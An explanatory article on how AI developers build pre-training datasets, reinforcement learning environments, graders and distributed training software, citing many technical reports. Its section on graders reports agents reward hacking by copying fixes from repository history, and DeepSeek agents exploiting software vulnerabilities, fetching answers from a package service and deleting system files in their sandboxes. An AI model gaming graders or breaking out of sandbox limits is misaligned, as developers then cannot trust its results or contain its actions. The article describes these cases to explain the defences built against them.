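OpenAI credited more people for GPT-4's pre-training data than for any other part of its pre-training, but didn't describe their work. Developers who publish their datasets describe this work in more detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the pipeline behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier lab. A larger lab probably goes through similar steps, though it may have sources and filters that outsiders don't know about.

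### Finding sources and extracting text

Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has grown since 2007. The company Hugging Face used 96 of its snapshots to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic crawl the web themselves. The Olmo team also ran a crawler, but only for academic PDFs, and collected 238 million documents. The crawler identified itself to websites, obeyed their rules for automated visitors and didn't bypass paywalls.

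Staff also have to check the licence on each source, including text that other models wrote. The Olmo team got good results from a dataset of rewritten maths pages, but the dataset carried extra restrictions because its makers had used Meta's Llama models. The team therefore wrote its own version with Qwen3, which raised maths scores at least as much in a short training test. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that anyone who trains a model on a particular Nvidia dataset and distributes that model becomes subject to terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because those models generated some of the text.

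Next, engineers have to separate the text of each page from its menus, cookie notices and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much of this clutter. They ran an open-source extractor on the original pages, and a model trained on the result did better than one trained on the supplied text. Text is harder to extract from PDFs. The Olmo team converted them with its own tool, olmOCR, and used a simpler program on pages where olmOCR failed. It dropped any document that needed the simpler program for more than 1 page in 250. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vision model built to recover text from Korean PDFs.

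A small classifier then estimates the language of each document. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. These classifiers make mistakes, and a later filter in the Olmo pipeline caught non-English PDFs that the first check had missed.

### Filtering for quality

The first quality filters are simple rules that remove pages that come from blocklisted sites, are very short or very long, or are full of symbols or repeated phrases. Together with the language check, such rules cut the Olmo web collection by 84.6%.

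A filtering rule can improve a dataset but remove too much of it. Penedo and colleagues tested the rules used to build C4, an older dataset, using HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Dropping lines that lack closing punctuation raised the score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules combined raised the score further than the punctuation rule did alone, and removed only about 7%.

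After applying the rules, engineers usually train a classifier to score the remaining text. The Olmo team took its examples of good text from sources such as chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and its bad examples from ordinary web pages. The team sorted its collection into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, which gave 480 groups that it could include in different amounts.

Such a classifier can badly misjudge text unlike its examples. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's staff discovered after training had started that their classifiers were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations. Errors like this are easiest to find by reading the documents. The K2 Team calls this one of its most valuable practices, and wrote a small program that displays random samples from any stage of the pipeline.

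Filtering for personal information also takes judgement. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain someone's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public. The Olmo team had people work out which types of document were unsuitable, then used language models to identify documents of those types. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained at that stage.

### Removing near-duplicates with MinHash

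Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function turns each document into a short number, and identical documents get identical numbers. This method misses near-copies, such as two copies of a press release with different footers. Comparing every pair of documents directly is also infeasible, since the Olmo team still had 12.8 billion web documents after removing exact copies, which makes about 8 × 10^19 pairs.

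MinHash is a way of finding likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair. In FineWeb's version it works as follows:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either.
2. Apply a hash function to every run and keep only the smallest result. Any of the runs is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so two documents get the same one with probability *s*.
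3. Repeat this with many different hash functions, and divide the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if they agree on all *r* numbers in at least one band.

The two documents agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so they fail to agree on it with probability 1 − s^r. They fail on all *b* bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore

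P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

To find near-duplicate documents, FineWeb used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if they agree on all 8 hashes in at least one band. For documents with a similarity of 0.75, the chance of agreeing on a given band is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance of missing on all 14 bands is about 0.90^14, or 0.23, so the method matches 77% of such pairs. At a similarity of 0.5, the chance per band is only about 0.004, and the method matches about 5% of pairs.

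*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the same formula with the letters swapped. That dataset used 450 bands of 20, which separates similar from dissimilar documents more sharply:

| Similarity | Matched with 14 bands of 8 | Matched with 450 bands of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The sharper setting needs 9,000 hashes per document, about 80 times as many as the setting Penedo and colleagues chose. They decided that using fewer hashes was worth the extra errors near the threshold.

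Grouping the matched pairs introduces another kind of error. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have much less in common. FineWeb kept one random document from each cluster, so it could keep A and discard C. The Olmo team reduced this risk by checking the similarity of every pair within a cluster.

The scope of the search for duplicates also matters. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens but hardly improved the trained model. They then examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text in the process. A model trained on the discarded text, after duplicates within it were removed, performed better than one trained on the surviving text. One likely explanation is that good pages stayed online and reappeared in later snapshots, while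 much of the junk appeared only once and so was kept. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

That was in 2024, and the Olmo team has since gone back to removing duplicates across the whole collection. It then deliberately adds repetition, with up to seven copies of the best documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese text, gets a similar result by a different method. Its pipeline keeps one document per cluster and records a weight for it. The weight is higher for larger clusters but capped for very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate.

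### What remains after filtering

The following table shows how much of the Olmo web collection survived each step.

| Stage | Documents (billions) |
|---|---:|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 |
| After rules and language filtering | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 |

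The 9.7 billion documents contained 8.14 trillion tokens. The final mixture had 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 4.51 trillion (76%), counting repeats, came from these documents. Most of the rest came from academic PDFs and code.

The percentage removed at each step depends on the order of the steps. The Olmo team applied its rules first, then removed 67% of its documents as exact copies. Reflection removed exact copies first and lost about 60%, so the two figures can't be used to work out which team started with more duplicated text.

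Engineers also have to remove test questions from the training data, because a model trained on the answers gets misleadingly high scores. The K2 Team searched its data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in benchmark questions, extended each match, and deleted the whole document if the overlap was close enough. This removed 88,625 documents, a tiny fraction of the total. About 85% of the matches came from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder successor. The team acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

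### Generating and rewriting text

Good web text is limited, so developers increasingly have language models write more of it, sometimes by reworking existing pages. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes the tasks in Nvidia's method, which include rephrasing a document, turning it into questions and answers, and listing its main facts. Nvidia produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano by applying prompts for five such tasks to pages it had previously left unchanged.

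Another approach generates the problems too. When the K2 Team repeatedly asked a model for programming tasks, the results tended to be similar. The team therefore added a random programming concept, a piece of real code, and settings such as difficulty and subject area to each request, and produced 259 million tasks. To check this much text for repetition, the team compressed it, since repetitive text compresses better. The output of an early version of another pipeline compressed much better than natural text, which showed that it lacked variety.

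The K2 Team found other faults by reading the output. Most of the maths problems with the longest solutions were about whether a large number was prime or what its factors were, though the team had expected them to be the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4% of the problems but 59% of the Qwen3 solutions that ran over the length limit. In the programming data, 73% of the tasks ended with a good luck message, which the team deleted.

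The K2 Team didn't check most of its synthetic solutions for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would throw these away and make the data less varied. This is plausible for pre-training, where the model learns from every token. The final models do well on maths tests, but this doesn't show that checked data would have been worse.

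The evidence on whether synthetic text helps is mixed. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's team reports training an existing model for another 100 billion tokens. Adding synthetic questions and answers raised its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average maths score hardly changed. The team generated these questions from the training portions of public datasets, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares real web text, synthetic text and a mixture of the two in training runs of 10 billion tokens. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439.

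Different kinds of rewriting also seem to improve different abilities. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, in models with 400 million parameters, leaving out reformatted text mainly hurt world knowledge and commonsense reasoning, while leaving out rephrased text hurt language understanding. The Olmo team tested several of Nvidia's rewritten datasets and kept only the questions and answers, because the others did worse than natural text.

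Developers also disagree about when to train on questions, answers and conversations. The Olmo team keeps them out of pre-training, partly because they affect test scores so strongly that they can hide the effect of other sources. The K2 Team includes them from the start. The developers of A.X K2 add instruction-style data late in pre-training.

### Choosing the mixture

Staff have to decide how much of each kind of text to use. The K2 Team compared three mixtures, one heavy in web text, one in instruction-style data and one in maths. Web text made up 36.8% of the tokens in the web-heavy mixture and 23.0% in the instruction-heavy one, while instruction-style data made up 4.1% and 13.1% respectively. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each mixture and averaged its scores on 13 benchmarks. The instruction-heavy mixture had the highest average, at 40.5, and the web-heavy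 one had the lowest, at 36.6.

The team chose the web-heavy mixture anyway. For each candidate, it had trained 33 small models of different sizes and fitted curves for how their loss fell with more parameters and data. It used these curves to predict the loss of much larger models, and a second set of fitted formulas to convert the predicted losses into benchmark scores. For a model with 31.2 billion parameters, the predicted score was 57.4 with the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 with the instruction-heavy one. The team's explanation is that instruction-style data helps small models quickly, but then there is nothing new to learn from it.

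The scores at 1.5 billion parameters were measured, but the reversal is a forecast. It is for a model about 20 times larger than the largest used to fit the curves, and for about 340 times the largest amount of data used to fit them. The K2 Team didn't train the rejected mixtures at full size, so we don't know whether it made the right choice. The predicted difference between the best and worst mixtures is also small, and the team found that adding new and varied data helped more than adjusting the proportions.

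The Olmo team had many more categories to balance. It trained groups of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mixture, and fitted a formula to their results to predict how other mixtures would perform. As a rule of thumb, it trained five models per category, so 24 web topics would need about 120. It then searched for the best predicted mixture that didn't repeat any source too often. In tests on models with one billion parameters, the team's chosen mix of web topics improved the average score, though scores fell on 13 of 54 tasks.

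Data sources keep changing while a team is choosing how to mix them. For example, the Olmo team's PDFs were ready much later than its web text. To avoid starting again, the team froze the proportions it had already chosen, treated that mixture as a single source, and tested only how to combine it with the new material.

### Delivering the data to the training run

The training program takes tokens as input, not raw text, so engineers also build a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The K2 Team's first tokenizer split Python code and JSON, a common data format, into more tokens than other developers' tokenizers did. The extra tokens waste computing power, so the team added more Python and JSON to the text it used to build the vocabulary.

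Engineers also shuffle the documents so that the model doesn't train on a long stretch of one source. The K2 Team's collection was too large to shuffle in memory, so the team's program assigned each document at random to one of many temporary files, each small enough to fit in memory, and then shuffled each file separately. Fixed random seeds let the team reproduce the order later.

Training may begin before the data is finished. The K2 Team started its largest run before all its data pipelines were ready, then chose the mixture for the second phase so that the data across both phases would match what its other models had been trained on.

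### Why data choices need training runs

Judging a dataset without training a model on it would take much less compute, but the obvious shortcuts, such as using training loss, don't work well. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an earlier model in the Olmo family, warns that a lower loss may only mean that a dataset is easier to learn. For example, a dataset of near-identical pages would be very easy to predict but would teach a model very little.

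Expert intuition isn't reliable either. Penedo and colleagues expected removing more duplicates to help, and only learned otherwise by training models. The OLMoE team added Reddit discussions to its data, found no consistent gain, and had no strong intuition why. The Olmo 3 team later rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions and gained 3 points on MMLU in a mid-training test, so whether a source helps can evidently depend on its form.

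The Olmo team ran many of these tests for mid-training, using a standard method it calls a microanneal. Staff take an existing model and train it further on 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion from the web. They compare the result with the same model trained further on 10 billion web tokens, to separate the benefit of the source from that of extra training. The team used 80 short runs to assess 25 sources of maths data, and kept five. Promising sources then went into longer tests of the whole mixture, because a source that helps on its own may add little when combined with others.

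Small tests can miss problems that affect training at full scale, such as duplicate documents. Suppose that a dataset of 20 trillion tokens contains 100 copies of every document. A random sample of 1 trillion tokens would contain about five copies of each, but a sample of 1 billion would contain almost no duplicates, so training a model on it wouldn't show how much the repetition hurts. Penedo and colleagues show this with a simulation. They used 350 billion tokens for their main tests of duplicate removal but only 28 billion for tests of filters.

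The effects can be large enough to justify this expense. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's comparison of three web datasets, each used to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. This spread of about 7 points is larger than the gain from the paper's proposed new architecture.

Much data work is therefore experimental research, in which staff form a hypothesis, design a fair comparison and decide how much to trust a small result. A benchmark designer could quite easily turn a microanneal into a task, since it has fixed data, a small budget and a score. The discovery that a classifier scores advertisements highly would be harder to turn into a task, because nobody at Nvidia had posed that problem in advance.

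### How much of development is data work?

The best public evidence is still the GPT-4 credits, where just over half of the people listed under pre-training worked on data. This is a share of people, not hours, and it excludes people who collected human preference data for post-training.

Published timelines leave this work out. The Olmo team reports that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter model, but much of the data work was done before training started. The K2 Team's chart of training time explicitly excludes the gaps for data preparation and ablations.

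Computing power gives a rough measure of the scale of experiments. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to test their choices for FineWeb, using an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Olmo team used 1,024 of the same chips for 56 days, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The FineWeb tests equal roughly 6% of that, though the two projects are separate and the figure excludes the computing power used to process or generate text. It is also a poor guide to staff time, since a person can spend a week reading documents without using a GPU.

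The number of pages a technical report spends on data may not reflect how much work staff put into it. Data takes up about half of *K2-Horizon*, but the K2 Team wrote that much partly because other developers rarely disclose this work.

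## Building reinforcement learning environments, graders and human data

Pre-training staff mostly collect and clean existing text. Reinforcement learning needs environments, and for some models building them has become the main work of post-training. The team at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it kept to established training algorithms and put almost all its post-training effort into data and environments. It credits them with essentially all the gains it saw. The report is good evidence of where one team's effort went, but it can't show what a better algorithm would have contributed, because the team didn't try to improve the algorithm.

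Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and newer labs for Epoch AI's newsletter. They found that people in the industry use the word "environment" loosely. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, so developers' counts of environments aren't directly comparable.

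### From a bug report to a training task

One founder told Barber and Denain that labs care a lot about whether customers will pay for a skill and whether a program can check the result. Fixing bugs in unfamiliar software meets both criteria. The founder also expected office work, such as filing expense reports, to be a fast-growing area. Staff can also look for skills that the current model lacks. DeepSeek's employees report failures from their own work with the model, and the team builds imitations of the tools involved to train the model on similar cases.

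Next, the lab needs bugs for the model to fix. Public code repositories contain millions of pull requests (proposed changes to a program), many of which fix a problem that someone had described in writing. The description can serve as the model's instruction, and the tests that came with the fix as the grader. Most pull requests are unsuitable, for instance because they include no tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an open collection that started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, or less than 5%.

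Engineers then put the old, faulty version of the code in a container, a package that includes the libraries and settings the code needs, so that every attempt starts from the same state. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) team had an AI agent install the software and get the tests running. The team checked each grader by applying the original programmer's fix, and kept the environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any test that had passed before.

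This check shows that the grader accepts one correct answer. The grader might still reject other correct answers or accept wrong ones.

### False passes and false failures

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, gives examples of faulty tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Some tests expected the program's output to contain a spelling mistake from the original code, so a model that fixed the bug but spelled the word correctly would fail. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions that the model couldn't read, and other tests checked something unrelated to the instructions.

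The team built an AI judge to find such tasks and compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was between 91 and 95 on whether the instructions were clear, but between 75 and 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. The second question is harder because answering it requires working out what the tests really check.

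Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. In a well-known example, the container includes later versions of the repository's code, so an agent can look up the fix, copy it and pass the tests. The Qwen Team had deleted the later history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but its agents still searched the history in 21% of attempts. Those attempts passed 57% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. In another 4% of attempts, agents retrieved material containing the solution, and 72% of those passed. Agents may be more likely to look for shortcuts on certain kinds of task, so these differences don't measure exactly how much a shortcut helps.

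The team then filtered out faulty tasks and added a program that monitored the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Across three coding benchmarks, the rate of solutions that relied on a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all attempts, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have seemed worse to anyone who looked only at the test results.

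Tests also can't measure qualities such as good design. The Qwen Team found that graders that only read a web page's code tended to reward length, so it built one that opens the page in a browser and tries it out. For slide decks, a vendor may hire management consultants or designers to write a rubric (a list of criteria for awarding marks), according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

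Environment builders also need to know some security. During DeepSeek's training runs, agents exploited newly disclosed software vulnerabilities and obtained answers from a service that distributes software packages. Others deleted system files and crashed their own environments. In response, the engineers restricted each sandbox's permissions and network access.

### Setting the difficulty

A correct grader is still useless if the task is much too hard or too easy. DeepSeek-V3.2's training algorithm makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. Each attempt *i* has an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

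A_i = R_i − mean(R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward and mean(R) is the average for the group. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and one of eight attempts passes. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt passes, and suppose the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts pass with probability p^k and all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that the group is informative is therefore

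1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

| Pass rate | Informative groups, 8 attempts | Informative groups, 64 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |

When a model passes a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no successes, so the computing power spent on them is wasted. Making 64 attempts per group helps, but takes eight times as much computing power and still yields only 1.3 successes on average. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

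One person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and harder tasks make better use of the computing power. The formula doesn't explain this advice, since 94% of groups of eight would still be informative at that pass rate.

The formula also applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. Partial credit, or a penalty for long answers like the one in DeepSeek-V3.2, can give different rewards to attempts that would otherwise tie.

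A task that a model never solves may be too hard for now, or it may be broken. The Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those its model never solved. A founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero is safe to keep only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer. DeepSeek used a less demanding check for its synthetic tasks, keeping those that its model solved at least once in 100 tries. This removes most impossible tasks, but many of those that remain may be inefficient. A task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of being kept, yet only 8% of its groups of eight attempts would be informative.

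Pass rates rise as the model improves, so staff have to keep measuring them. Some tasks that are too hard at the start of a training run become useful later, which is why one researcher recommended including tasks with a wide range of difficulty.

### Running copies and reusing tasks

Training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at once. Its engineers wrote their own system for placing sandboxes on machines, and raised the number one machine could hold before performance noticeably suffered from roughly 1,000 to more than 2,500. This system is separate from the software that coordinates generating attempts with updating the model. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a secondary account of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 51 million sandboxes. Both figures are counts of running copies, so we can't infer from them how many different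 tasks either model practised on.

Faults continue to appear once a task is in use. DeepSeek rechecks a task each time it uses it in a new run, using the new attempts. For coding tasks, several agents first try to solve each new environment, and another agent then inspects the environment and the attempts. A repair agent corrects any faults and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and the task then goes back for inspection.

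Developers can also reuse a task that the model has mastered. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes three ways to update an environment that has already passed its checks: writing a new task for it, inserting a new fault or making the existing task harder. Developers then don't have to build and test another container. Kourabi and Patel add that labs keep records of old attempts and use them in later stages such as mid-training.

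### Synthetic environments and transfer

Several developers have published the number of tasks or environments in their collections. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 real coding tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the team used 85,267 tasks: 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 tasks that involve writing code to solve problems in areas such as maths, and 4,417 general tasks.

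The general tasks belong to 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. Given a subject such as travel, the agent collects data, writes tools for searching it, and proposes a simple task with a solution and a checking program. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checking program. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. The number of possible plans is huge, but a short program can check any one of them.

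In this method, the same agent writes both the solution and the checker. If it misunderstands its own instruction, both programs can contain the same error, and the solution will still pass the check.

The tasks are difficult. On a random sample of 50, the model that had written them solved 12% on the first try, and GPT-5 solved 62%. A model that DeepSeek trained only on these tasks improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, while one trained only on code and search did not. The MiMo team, however, found that training on code also improved results on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, so both findings could be right.

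How much work labs have to do depends on how far training transfers between skills. If practice at one skill improved most others, a lab could build a few excellent collections of training material and stop. Chetan Rane, who heads the environments product at the data company Scale AI, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some transfer happens but has fundamental limits. Scale AI sells training data, so it benefits if labs believe this, but labs' purchases in many fields suggest that they do believe it.

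### Recruiting, instructing and checking people

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had contractors write examples of good answers and rank answers that models had produced. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used it as the grader in reinforcement learning. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors now also design whole tasks, write expected solutions, specify what should earn a reward, and sometimes grade the results. Their contracts typically last at least three months.

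Labs often find these experts through vendors. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes automated video interviews that analyse applicants' speech as well as their answers. One vendor, Mercor, claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained more about managing experts than about finding them, including keeping them motivated and making sure that they weren't using a language model to do the work.

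circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, recounts how a friend who studied maths did this work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend wrote a question with a single answer, and a model tried to reason its way to that answer. If the reasoning went wrong, he marked the first faulty line and corrected it, and the model continued from there. Reaching a complete solution usually took up to three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question. Writing paid $50 an hour and reviewing paid $25, but the friend earned nothing for a question that the model answered too easily.

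That pay rule encourages people to write difficult questions, as the client presumably intended. It also rewards questions that are confusing or have a wrong official answer, because a model is likely to fail those too. The reviewers, who get half the pay, have to catch these flawed questions.

Staff can test how consistent reviewers are by giving two of them the same tasks. Suppose each approves 80 of 100 tasks and they give the same verdict on 80. Two people who each approved 80% of tasks at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), so much of the reviewers' agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a score this low, staff would probably recheck the instructions to find out whether the rubric was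 vague or the reviewers were careless. Reviewers with a high score could still be wrong, because they could all be making the same mistake.

Pay and deadlines affect quality as well. A contractor told bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while tripling the number of workers. This is one person's account, but a contractor in that position has a reason to rush. A lab that audits only finished tasks might see the errors without learning what caused them.

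Some developers try to avoid these problems by automating the work. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes its data pipeline as fully automatic, with no costly human annotation. People still have to design the pipeline and decide whether to trust its output.

### What labs buy

Barber and Denain's anonymous interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, DeepSeek-V3.2's 85,267 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $171 million, which helps explain the appeal of automation. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive rights make a purchase four to five times as expensive.

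The total spending figures are less reliable. The best-known one comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That was a possible budget, so it doesn't show what Anthropic spent. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors. The two figures cover different things, and neither is audited.

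ChinaTalk, relying partly on an unnamed source at a Chinese lab, reports that American firms sell Chinese labs about $500 million worth of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes a figure of $500 million a year to Forbes and notes that it covers data work in general, with no separate estimate for environments.

Environments are probably still cheap compared with computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If so, a lab that saves a few hundred dollars by using a badly made task will waste more than that on computing.

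### Who does the work

Labs divide this work between staff and vendors in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment companies and makes them follow its technical standards, while OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and is building its own human data team. They write that individual research teams have driven the purchases at Google DeepMind. They name no sources for most of these claims. A founder cited by Barber and Denain has seen labs bring more of the work in-house. This avoids paying vendors' margins and keeps training priorities secret. For tasks about AI research, the lab's own staff are also the experts.

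Using contractors makes it harder to measure how a lab's work is divided among activities. Suppose four employees spend 160 hours a week specifying and checking environments, while 30 contractors spend 1,200 hours building them. A survey of the lab's staff would record only 160 of the 1,360 hours, or about 12%. If the lab then hired all 30 contractors, environment building would appear to be one of its largest activities, even though nobody's work had changed.

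## Writing and debugging distributed training software

Training software feeds text and environments to a model and spreads the calculation over thousands of chips. Engineers write this software, make it fast, and work out why it sometimes gives wrong answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), which covers a model with 405 billion parameters, is one of the fullest public accounts of this work. The basic ways of dividing the calculation among chips have stayed the same since then, though models and chips have changed.

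### Dividing a model among chips

Llama 3 405B is far too big for one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's H100 GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs room for gradients, which record how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and for running averages that help set the size of each adjustment. A common arrangement needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 6.5 terabytes for this model, which would fill 81 of these chips before they processed any text. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved, pre-training on a single chip would also have taken about 3,000 years.

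Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

| Type of parallelism | What it divides | What the chips must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch of text | Gradients, at every step |
| Tensor | The matrices inside each layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline | The layers, into consecutive stages | Each stage's output, and gradients on the way back |
| Expert | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Data for each token, sent to its experts and back |

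With data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. The copies then average their gradients, so they all make the same adjustment and remain identical. Keeping complete copies wastes memory, so Meta used a "fully sharded" version, which divides the stored training state among the copies. The chips must then fetch some of what they need from one another.

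Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across chips. For example, two chips can each hold half of a matrix and compute half of the terms in every sum, but they have to add their partial sums before the calculation can continue. Chips do this many times per training step, so Meta kept each group of chips that shares a multiplication inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

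Pipeline parallelism needs less communication but leaves chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into *m* smaller pieces that pass through the stages in turn. If there are *p* groups of chips and each holds *v* separate blocks of layers, the ratio of idle time to working time is (p − 1)/(vm). With four groups, 12 pieces and one block each, this is 3/12, or 25%. Giving each group two smaller blocks halves the ratio but requires more messages. The stages also need to take the same amount of time, so Meta removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last, which have extra work.

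A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and selects a few for each token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on 2,048 GPUs that used an expert group size of eight and kept each group within one server. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

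For most of its work on 16,384 chips, Meta split each matrix among 8 chips and the layers among 16 such groups, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips and the cluster held 128 copies. For very long texts, Meta also divided each text among 16 groups of chips, which left room for only 8 copies.

Finding a combination that is fast and fits in memory takes experimentation, and a test on a small cluster can be misleading. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) estimates the memory needed to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40-gigabyte chips. One way of splitting the model needs 46 gigabytes per chip on a cluster of 64 chips, but 36 on a cluster of 256, where more copies of the model share the stored state. An engineer who tried it on 64 chips would run out of memory and might wrongly reject it for the larger cluster.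 Engineers therefore also write programs that predict memory use and speed. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) presents one and compares its predictions with measurements on up to 512 GPUs.

### Utilisation

Engineers judge the speed of training software partly by its utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training the model:

U = 6ND / (G × P × t).

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, G the number of chips, P each chip's peak operations per second, and t the training time in seconds. The factor of 6 is an approximation. For each parameter, predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters.

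Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the computing budget in Meta's report. On 16,384 chips, the software performed about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. The time needed at that speed is

3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds,

or about 67 days. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Meta used, so utilisation was roughly 40%. The real run didn't take exactly 67 days, since Meta used 8,192 chips for part of it and lost some time to interruptions.

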